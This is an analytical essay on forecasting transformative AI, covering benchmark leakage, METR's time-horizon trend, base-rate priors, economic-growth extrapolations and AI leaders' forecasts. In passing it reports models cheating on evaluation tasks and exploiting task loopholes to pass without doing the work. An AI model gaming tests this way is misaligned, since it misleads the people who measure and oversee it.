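Once a benchmark saturates, it can't measure further progress. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* adds that nobody can forecast the scores of much later systems, because tests hard enough to challenge them don't exist yet.

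### What makes progress look too fast

Test problems can leak into the material that companies train on, which Sarma and colleagues say has happened with many widely used tests. Suppose a system has memorised the answers to 20% of the problems and can solve 30% of the rest. It will score

$$20\% + 0.8 \times 30\% = 44\%$$

If the previous system had the same ability but no leaked answers, the 14-point rise would be due entirely to leakage. A constant amount of leakage inflates every score but doesn't make progress look much faster, so the bias toward early forecasts is largest while leakage is increasing.

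Companies can also train systems on tasks like those in the test. In reinforcement learning, a system practises tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to use for tasks such as choosing a research direction. Benchmark designers also favour checkable tasks, because they are easy to score. Benchmarks therefore tend to cover the skills that are improving fastest, and a forecaster who assumes all skills are improving at that rate will expect transformative AI too early.

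Some benchmark designers deliberately choose problems that current systems fail. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) gives Humanity's Last Exam as an example. If a designer removes every question that today's best models can answer, those models will score badly even if they could answer many similar questions. The next model may fail on different questions, so its score can jump without much improvement in ability.

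### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues at METR wanted a measure that could compare systems released years apart. They assembled 170 tasks in software and AI research. In one of the shortest, a person takes about three seconds to identify which of four files is a script. One of the longest takes eight hours and involves making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster.

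Skilled professionals then attempted most of the tasks, working for 2,529 hours in total. Kwa and colleagues took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of each task, and used researchers' estimates for 21 tasks that had no such timings. Each AI system attempted each task about eight times. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and for each system they fitted a curve that is equivalent to

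$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the system's 50% time horizon (the value of $t$ at which $p$ is one half), and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as $t$ increases. The 80% horizon is $h/4^{1/\beta}$. It was typically four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which implies that $\beta$ is around 0.9.

These horizons measure how long tasks take humans. As *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out, a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that an AI can work unattended for eight hours. It might take only minutes to finish a task that takes a human eight hours.

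Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each horizon against the system's release date and fitted a straight line. The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. They trust the doubling time more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every system's horizon by a similar factor and leave the slope of the line about the same.

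### How reliable the trend is

The slope still depends on the choice of tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. Some of the tasks it removed or changed had confusing instructions, which make AI look weaker than it is, while others had loopholes that let a system pass without doing the work, which make it look stronger.

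Inaccurate estimates of how long tasks take humans can also distort the slope. When Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from real software, horizons seemed to double about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks over a similar period. They suspect that annotators underestimated how long the easiest bugs take to fix, which would understate the horizons of weaker, older models and make progress look too fast.

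Measurements are least certain for the newest models, because few tasks are long enough to challenge them. METR's January task set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

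In spring 2026, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours. Its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. Counting these attempts as successes can only lengthen the estimated horizon. If cheating is useless to an employer, a forecast based on the higher figure will be too early.

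Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether every doubling of task length is equally hard for AI. They estimate that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Extending the recent trend would give dates that are too early if the growth came mostly from that easy stretch, but the horizons Lee lists grew faster after the stretch than during it. They rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, doubling about every six months. They then rose to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling about every three and a half months. Even the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 gives a doubling time of under five months.

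So far, forecasters who relied on the long-run trend have underestimated progress. If time horizons had doubled every 207 days from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, they would have reached about six hours a year later, but Mythos Preview reached at least 16. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the faster recent trend continued, and within two months METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. This is evidence that forecasts of the benchmark are biased late, though uncertainty about recent horizons makes the size of the bias hard to judge.

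METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker on tasks that need judgment than on coding. The models judged philosophical arguments less well than people did, and METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations the models designed useful.

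### Projecting to a month of work

Kwa and colleagues chose one working month, or 167 hours, as a milestone. If the horizon starts at $h_0$ hours and doubles every $D$ months, it reaches 167 hours after

$$D \log_2\frac{167}{h_0}$$

months. The table starts from Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Its horizons were at least 16 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%.

| Starting horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
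|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, 50% success | 14 months, mid-2027 | 24 months, spring 2028 |
| 3.1 hours, 80% success | 23 months, spring 2028 | 40 months, summer 2029 |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the milestone by about as much as the slower doubling time does. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was that the 50% horizon would reach the milestone in mid-2029, with an 80% interval of about two years. They warned that the interval left out future changes in the trend and differences between their tasks and real work, which they considered larger sources of uncertainty than those it included.

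The true horizon of Mythos Preview may have been longer than 16 hours, so the dates in the top row could be too late. *The Customer Is the Builder* leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours. This avoids relying on poor measurements but also removes the newest evidence on whether growth is speeding up.

AI could shorten the doubling time by helping with its own development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic's internal index of AI ability had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the growth of time horizons sped up by the same factor, a four-month doubling time would become 2.1 months, and the 14 months in the table would become seven.

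Whether the acceleration lasts depends partly on its cause. METR attributed most of it to AI and was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't responsible. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, progress could slow when spending does, and a forecast based on the faster rate would predict transformative AI too early.

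The trend may also not be a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Kwa and colleagues note that AGI might have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential never reaches. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon grows from 16 hours to a working month in about 12 months, only slightly sooner than in the table. It becomes infinite after 40 months. Curves that give nearly the same date for a horizon of a working month can therefore give very different dates for longer horizons.

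### Why a month-long horizon may not be enough

A system with a 50% horizon of one month would still fail half of its month-long tasks. If its 80% horizon is a fifth as long and the success curve keeps its shape, the formula gives these horizons:

| Chance of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 167 hours |
| 80% | 33 hours |
| 95% | 5.5 hours |
| 99% | 48 minutes |

The last two rows are especially uncertain, because Kwa and colleagues had too little data to measure horizons at very high success rates. Low reliability matters less when results are easy to check. A company that can test a computer program automatically could run ten attempts and keep one that works, while a surgeon or a bank can't do this. Using the 50% horizon to predict when transformative AI will arrive would therefore be more reasonable if the transformation came through software research than if it required AI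 to take over most jobs.

Real tasks also depend on knowledge of a particular workplace. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software problems to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. If the milestone is a month of work by an experienced employee, a horizon measured in contractors' time is 5 to 18 times too long. Correcting this adds 9 to 17 months to the forecast date if the horizon doubles every four months, or 16 to 29 months if it doubles every seven.

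Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is larger still. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about agents doing research inside the companies, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks would give tasks 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. A constant 33-fold gap would delay a milestone by about 20 months if task lengths double every four months. Naam thinks the gap is growing, in which case the delay would be longer.

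Time horizons at OpenAI appear to have grown much faster at 50% success than at 80%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the type of curve METR uses to the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. This is a rough calculation from two points, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data, but the 16-minute figure is close to Naam's estimate.

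Impossible assignments could explain part of the difference. If 15% of the tasks that researchers give to agents are too vague to complete, or fail because a tool is broken, the success rate can never exceed 85%. With $\beta$ at 0.86, the 80% horizon would then fall from a fifth to a twenty-fifth of the 50% horizon on the solvable tasks. Like faulty benchmark problems, these assignments would make a forecast based on the 80% horizon too late. Naam adjusts for such failures and says that the remaining uncertainty doesn't overturn his conclusions. People may also assign harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

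The main reply to the critics is that messy work may lower AI's performance without slowing its improvement. Kwa and colleagues rated the messiness of their longer tasks using 16 features of real work, such as limited resources and a changing environment. AI did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy ones. If this holds for real jobs, correcting for messiness would move the forecast by a fixed amount, as in the calculations above. But a program graded AI's work on even the messiest tasks, so the results can't show how quickly AI is improving at work where people disagree about what counts as success.

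METR's "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper only below that budget. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where it estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, and the estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The result suggests that AI can be cheaper than people for small improvements but more expensive for larger research projects, though the human costs are very uncertain and newer models may do better.

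If someone treats the date of a software milestone as the date of transformative AI, any further delay before companies reorganise around the technology would be target mismatch. Second Thoughts makes a similar point about the 2025 study, which many readers took to mean that AGI would arrive within five years. Kwa and colleagues themselves distinguish a one-month horizon on software tasks from "1-month AGI", which would outperform most experts given a month to do a task in their own field. They also can't rule out a transformation by a system that succeeds on only half of its month-long tasks, so a forecaster who waits for high reliability in every job could predict too late a date.

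### AI 2027 and its grades

The AI Futures Project has relied heavily on METR's work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group as calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario with enough dated predictions for the group to grade.

Observer reports that in February 2026 the authors judged progress to have been about two-thirds as fast as they had expected. Todd cites a later update that put it at 70–90%. If progress continues at a constant fraction $f$ of the forecast pace, an event forecast for $m$ months after publication will happen after $m/f$ months. The end of 2027 was 32 months after publication, so an event forecast for then would happen in spring 2029 at two-thirds of the pace, early 2029 at 70% and spring 2028 at 90%.

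Progress has been slower than *AI 2027* forecast, which means its forecast had an early bias, but time horizons have grown faster than the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists expected. The grades don't show that the scenario's final dates are too early by the same proportion. In *AI 2027*, AI increasingly speeds up its own development, so early delays would also postpone that acceleration, but a stronger acceleration than *AI 2027* assumed could make up for them.

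Todd also notes that the scenario was the authors' modal forecast, the course of events they thought most likely, and that their median dates were later. A mode can come before the median without any bias. If a forecaster thinks 2027 is the most likely year but also gives substantial probability to the 2030s and 2040s, the median could be years after 2027. Readers who took 2027 as an even-odds date mistook the forecast for an earlier one than the authors had made.

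The scenario was too slow on at least one measure, revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, but according to Todd, Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $65 billion at that time.

Commentators now disagree about whether AI is behind or ahead of the scenario. Naam says the scenario overestimated the length of the research tasks that AI can do in practice by a factor of more than 100. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR's Anthropic findings as putting AI several months ahead. They are measuring different things. Naam looks at the work that agents finish alone, while the doubling of Anthropic's pace came mostly from AI assisting human researchers, who remained in control. An assistant that fails at most long tasks can still save a researcher a lot of time. If such help is enough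 to bring about transformative AI, forecasts based on what agents can do alone will be too late. But if AI must run whole projects without people, a forecast that extends Anthropic's recent pace could be too early.

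## Base rates and long-run economic growth

Forecasts based on benchmarks depend on which benchmarks the forecaster trusts. Tom Davidson's base-rate model needs no benchmarks because it uses only the time that similar projects have taken, and, unlike superforecasters, Davidson does not adjust the result for news. Extrapolations of world economic growth use even less information about AI.

### Each year as a failed trial

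In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Since then, this person has heard only how much effort has gone into the field and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

The simplest way to turn this into a forecast is Laplace's rule of succession. After $n$ failures and no successes, it gives the next attempt a $1/(n+2)$ chance of success. For 2020, after 64 failed years, that is 1 in 66 for a single year and about 20% over 16 years. But the rule also implies that researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. A forecaster who starts with probabilities that high will still have them too high after 64 failures, so the rule is biased toward predicting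 AGI too early.

Davidson replaces the 50% with a much lower first-year probability, $1/c$. After $n$ failed years, the chance of success in the next year is $1/(n+c)$. Multiplying the chances of failure over the next $m$ years gives

$$P(\text{no AGI in } m \text{ years}) = \frac{n+c-1}{n+m+c-1}$$

By 2026 there had been 70 failed years. With $c$ at 300, the chance of no AGI in the next ten years is $369/379$, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 2.6%. With $c$ at 50, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7.8%.

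With $c$ at 300, the chance of success in the first ten years of research was 3.2%, and seventy years of failure have lowered the ten-year chance by only about half a percentage point. Somebody who gives AGI a very low chance by 2036 can't justify this by the failures alone. They must also have thought, before research began, that AGI would probably take centuries.

The model's medians are very late, at 2395 for $c=300$ and 2145 for $c=50$. Each further year without AGI moves both medians two years later instead of one, because each failure also lowers the yearly chance of success.

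### Counting researchers or computing power

A calendar year is a poor measure of research effort, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore also uses two other kinds of trial. The table gives his 2021 estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| A 1% increase in all the researcher-years so far | 2% | 8% | 15% |
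| A 1% increase in the largest amount of compute used to develop one system | 2% | 15% | 22–28% |
| Combined estimate | 1% | 8% | 18% |

The combined estimate also gives some weight to AGI being impossible. It reaches 20% by 2100, with a range of 5–35%.

Counting researchers raises the estimate because AI has grown faster than most fields. Davidson uses 4.3% a year as the normal growth rate of research effort and about 11% for AI, so each calendar year of AI research contains about 2.5 times the normal number of trials. In the formula, the 64 past years become 160 trials and the 16 future years become 40. With $c$ at 300, the chance of success is $40/499$, or 8%.

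The compute version gives a higher probability because Davidson expected computing power to keep growing quickly, which puts many trials in the years before 2036. It also gives half its weight to a late start date, which excludes most of the past failures. However, it takes its forecasts of prices and spending from Cotra's compute model, so if those forecasts are wrong, both models will be wrong in the same direction.

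### Which way the choices push

Davidson thought that ignoring current systems made his near-term probabilities too high, because the systems of 2021 were nowhere near AGI. When he assumed that AGI would not arrive by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%. AI has improved so much since then that ignoring current systems probably now makes the forecast too late, though this depends on whether the progress is evidence that AGI is near.

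The size of this late bias depends on how strong the evidence is, which is in effect what people disagree about when they disagree about benchmarks. Suppose the abilities of today's systems are ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. With $c$ at 300, the odds of AGI by 2036 rise from 10:369 to 100:369, and the probability from 2.6% to 21%. To reach 50%, those abilities would have to be about 37 times as likely, or about 12 times if $c$ is 50.

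The choice of comparison cases can make the forecast too early. Davidson lists 11 major achievements in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out projects that failed, so AGI looks easier than it should. His optimistic reading gives a 50% chance of success within 50 years ($c=50$). His conservative reading, which tries to allow for the missing failures, gives 25% within 100 years ($c=300$). This correction cuts the ten-year forecast by two thirds, but he had to judge its size because he had no count of the failures.

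Other comparisons give values in between. AI Impacts found that an unsolved mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year, which would put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 4%. The conjectures weren't chosen for having been solved, so this comparison largely avoids the selection problem, but proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI.

Changing the start date can raise or lower the forecast. Davidson considers 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, and 1650, when philosophers began trying to express reasoning in symbols. The table applies the formula to the ten years from 2026.

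| Start of research | $c=50$ | $c=300$ | $c=1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 | 2.3% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 1956 | 7.8% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| 2000 | 11.8% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

An earlier start date adds more failures to the count, which makes the forecast later. The 1650 row exaggerates this effect because it gives a 17th-century year the same weight as a year of modern research. The start date hardly matters if $c$ is large, because a forecaster who never expected quick success learns little from not seeing it.

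A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's explanation of the model, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" of AGI, let alone to give it a probability. Davidson accepts that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic. He simulated a project in which researchers must complete several steps in order, so that success is very unlikely at first. When he gave the simulation and the original model the same chance of success within 100 years, their yearly chances were within a factor of two of each other after about 50 years. However, he assumed no knowledge of how many steps remained, which is what a forecaster would most like to know.

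In a comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, another reader argued that the model is biased towards late arrival dates. If interest in when AGI will arrive keeps growing until it does, most of the people who ever ask will live shortly before its arrival. This is weak evidence, because it requires treating ourselves as a random sample of everyone who will ever ask, and interest could fall again without AGI arriving.

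### Extrapolating ten thousand years of growth

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, studied estimates of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The time the economy takes to double has become much shorter over this period, whereas under exponential growth it would have stayed the same.

Roodman explains why with an example economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. In the next generation, investment is four times as large, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output reaches 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

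In Roodman's fitted model, growth doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold, according to Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. The growth rate $g$ is therefore proportional to output raised to the power $B = \ln 2/\ln 3.5 \approx 0.55$. Ignoring random shocks, it changes at a rate of $Bg^2$, and the time it takes to rise from $g_0$ to $g_1$ is

$$t = \frac{1}{B}\left(\frac{1}{g_0} - \frac{1}{g_1}\right)$$

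In the model, output becomes infinite after a finite time, $1/(Bg_0)$. The model puts growth in 2020 at 7%, which gives 26 years, or 2046. Roodman's full version, which includes shocks, has a median of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years either side. That range doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong. Roodman takes the result as a sign that growth could accelerate sharply, most plausibly because of AI, though he doesn't believe that output will become infinite. His newer paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026), again reports a median of 2047.

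The main evidence of early bias is that the world economy has been growing at well below 7% a year. Davidson made the model start from more realistic rates and recalculated when growth would reach 30% a year, his threshold for *explosive growth*.

| Growth in 2020 | Years to 30% growth, from the formula | Davidson's median date |
|---|---|---|
| 7%, the model's own figure | 20 | 2043 |
| 3.5%, the world average over the previous 20 years | 46 | About 2075 |
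| 2%, typical of rich countries | 84 | About 2110 or later |

Growth has since been closer to the bottom of this range. *Global economic resilience masks an uneven growth outlook* (2026) puts it at 2.7% for 2025. The World Bank's *Most of the developing world is turning into a development-free zone* forecasts an average of 2.5% for the 2020s, the slowest decade since the 1960s. Starting the formula from 2.7% in 2025 gives 30% growth around 2086.

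Roodman tested the model by fitting it to the data before a given date and simulating what came next. All four output figures since 1990 were lower than the model predicted, but output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the simulations. A forecaster using this method in 1700 would therefore have expected the industrial revolution too late. Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation and that the current one could too.

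There is also a reason to expect Roodman's model to give dates that are too early now. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This loop broke in the richest countries around 1880, when families began having fewer children as they became wealthier. Davidson argues that Roodman's model in effect assumes the loop is still running. The broken loop explains the slower growth better than bad luck does, and it implies that the bias will continue unless something replaces the missing population growth.

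Similar extrapolations have already failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated world population growth and predicted, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since fallen by half. *Human wealth evolution* (Sibani and Rasmussen, 2020) fitted a model to eight centuries of output per person in Britain, France and Sweden. In the fitted model, output became infinite around 2020.

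### Steady growth and the missing AI workers

Extrapolating only from recent history gives no explosive growth by 2100, or at any later date. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) reports that output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, cars and computers all arrived during that time without producing a lasting acceleration.

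Economists' forecasts are similar. In a survey that Davidson cites, their mean forecast for growth in output per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and every respondent thought it at least 90% likely that the average would be below 5%. But the respondents saw data only from the 20th century and answered no questions about AI or explosive growth. An average below 5% also doesn't rule out a late boom, since 72 years of 2% growth followed by eight years of 30% growth average 4.8%.

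In some growth models, growth has held steady at 2% because the rising number of researchers has offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. As population growth slows, these models predict that economic growth will slow too, which makes explosive growth look even less likely.

Davidson replies that the steady trend comes from a world in which only people can do most kinds of work. A richer economy can build more factories but not more workers. If AI could replace people in both production and research, more output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and more output. This would restart the old loop, with growth in the number of AI systems replacing population growth. Many of the models economists use to explain steady growth predict explosive growth once machines can substitute well enough for people.

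If Davidson is right, extending the 2% trend biases forecasts towards late dates, because the trend contains no information about when AI labour will become available. But if some essential tasks are hard to automate, they could limit growth across the whole economy, and the trend could continue. Past growth can't show which of these will happen, because no economy has yet had AI workers of this kind.

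Because of the same gap, Roodman's date is not a safe lower bound. His model's date is too early if nothing restarts the feedback loop, but AI could restart it before 2043, and growth might then accelerate faster than it did in the past. Both extrapolations also estimate when the economy will be transformed, rather than when AI will be capable of transforming it.

### Why crude methods are useful for triangulation

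Leaked test answers, badly chosen software tasks and wrong estimates of algorithmic progress can all distort forecasts based on benchmarks or compute. They don't affect Davidson's calendar-year forecast, which needs only the number of years since 1956 and a guess at how hard AGI is. Nor do they affect Roodman's work, which uses data from economic history. The main errors in these methods therefore have different causes from those in benchmark and compute forecasts, which is the most important condition for triangulation.

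Davidson's base rate is not fully independent of the forecasts it is supposed to check. His compute version borrows from Cotra, and he sometimes adjusted his inputs after considering whether the resulting probabilities seemed reasonable. His sense of what was reasonable could have come from those same forecasts.

Base-rate methods can also share errors. Epoch AI describes one model based on how many times the economy doubled between earlier leaps to faster growth, and another that extends the historical rate of major insights in AI. Each gives an 8% chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2050, close to the 11% from Davidson's model. But all three leave out what current systems can do. If that omission makes one forecast too late, it probably makes the others too late as well, so their agreement adds little support for a late date.

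## What AI companies say and spend

Base-rate models use no information about current AI systems, whereas the leaders of AI companies see new systems before anyone else. This inside knowledge should reduce the random error in their forecasts. But they also gain when investors and recruits believe that AI will advance quickly, which gives them a reason to name early dates. Their forecasts for the next few months have usually been too early, mostly by less than a year.

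### What leaders know and what they gain

Leaders of AI companies seem to learn what new models can do months, rather than years, before the public. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview from March 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by about six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out. A lead of that length helps with forecasts for the next year but does little for forecasts of the next decade. Amodei also said that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people are using it, so even the developer's view is incomplete. Sarma and colleagues note that people in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data, so access to private data doesn't settle arguments about dates.

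Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent. This matters most to companies that depend on outside investors. Google can fund AI research from its other profits, and Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, has estimated that AGI is five to ten years away. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said in 2024 that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade. Both forecasts are later than Amodei's, which is consistent with fundraising making forecasts earlier, but two people are too few to test this.

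Regulation could bias forecasts in either direction. A leader who wants governments to act can make the case seem more urgent by predicting an early date, while one who fears new rules has a reason to play down the speed of progress. Sarma and colleagues say that AI companies may be reluctant to share figures on how much of their research AI has automated, partly because regulators might respond. Outsiders who don't see those figures may predict that transformative AI will arrive later than it does.

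There is no clear case of a leader naming a late date to avoid regulation, so the only evidence for this late bias is that leaders have a motive. If the threat of regulation grows, their forecasts could become later, and a correction for early bias based on their 2025 forecasts would then be too large.

### Amodei's forecast about code

In the same interview, Amodei said he thought AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that it "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" within twelve months. He said programmers would still decide what to build and how the parts should fit together.

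The first deadline was therefore September 2025. The second forecast was weaker because Amodei said "may", but a photo caption in Fortune (2025) omitted that word and reported him as saying that AI would write all code within a year. He also didn't say whose code he meant, which makes a large difference.

| Which code | Share written by AI | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's | About 30% | April 2025 | Fortune (2026) |
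| Python functions by US programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site | About 29% | Published January 2026 | Fortune |
| Lines merged at Anthropic | About 50% | October 2025 | Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* |
| Anthropic's, according to a spokesperson | 70–90% | January 2026 | Fortune |
| Lines merged at Anthropic | Over 80% | May 2026 | Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* |

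If Amodei meant all programmers, the forecast failed badly. The Python study covers only one language on one site, but its figure is far below 90%.

The share of Anthropic's code that AI writes depends on what counts as code. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines added to the company's shared codebase in October 2025. It thought the share was probably closer to 90% than 50% if scripts that people run once and throw away were included. Amodei nevertheless told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but added that this applied to many teams and not uniformly.

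By May 2026, 14 months after the forecast, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged lines. Anthropic explains that its leaders' higher estimates, of 90% or more, include scripts and experimental code. It also calls the 80% figure conservative, because its records miss some of Claude's work and because some of the other lines come from automatic tools rather than people. Suppose Claude wrote 82% of the lines and automatic tools wrote half of the rest. Claude's share of the lines that either it or a person wrote would then be

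$$\frac{82}{82+9} \approx 90\%$$

AI's share of merged code had not reached 90% by the September 2025 deadline, but it may have by the following May. Redwood Research estimated that the forecast would take 9 to 15 months to come true, two to three times the 4.5-month midpoint of Amodei's range.

A forecast of no change would have been much worse. Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code. Amodei was right that the share would rise very quickly, and his date was probably off by much less than a cautious forecaster's would have been.

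The share of code written by AI is also a poor guide to how much work AI has automated, because AI makes it easy to produce code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of their code. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Someone who took 90% of code to mean 90% of programming work would therefore expect transformative AI too early, even if Amodei's forecast had come true on time.

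### How other forecasts turned out

The website AI Forecast Ledger lists 11 prominent forecasts in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By 4 September 2026 it had graded five, and only one had come true. Three of the four misses came from company leaders: Amodei's forecast about code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Musk was plainly wrong, but a lenient judge might have passed Altman's forecast because "join the workforce" is vague.

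This record probably exaggerates leaders' early bias, because the site deliberately chooses "the loudest" predictions. Suppose ten leaders forecast the date of the same event, with no bias and random errors that have a standard deviation of five years. The earliest of the ten dates would still be about 7.7 years too early on average, so a list that always picked the earliest forecast would make an unbiased group look strongly biased toward early dates.

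Grading forecasts by deadline adds to the problem. If somebody says that AI will do something by 2030 and it happens in 2026, the forecast counts as a success, even though its date was four years too late. If it happens in 2031, the forecast counts as a failure. This kind of grading can therefore show which forecasts were too early, but not which were too late.

Some bold forecasts have done well. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy". Todd counts Schmidt's forecast as a success because of results OpenAI announced in September and October 2026, although its Navier–Stokes proof was still unvalidated.

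In Todd's broader comparison, events that company leaders expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. This is better evidence of the size of their bias than the Ledger's list, though Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss.

It isn't clear how to apply this finding to longer forecasts. The delay was zero to 12 months and the wait was one to three times as long as forecast, but short-run results can't show whether to add the delay or multiply the wait. According to Sarma and colleagues, Amodei predicted in January 2026 that AI would reach the level of Nobel laureates across several fields within one to two years. Adding up to a year gives a range from January 2027 to January 2029, while multiplying the wait by up to three extends the range to January 2032. A ten-year forecast would become 10 to 11 years with the first correction and 10 to 30 with the second.

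Leaders' own accounts of their record don't help much either. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had progressed about as he expected, give or take a year or two. For a forecast that looks one to two years ahead, that margin is as long as the forecast period.

### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines a forecast that Anthropic made in its March 2025 policy recommendations to the White House. Anthropic expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and could work on their own for days or weeks.

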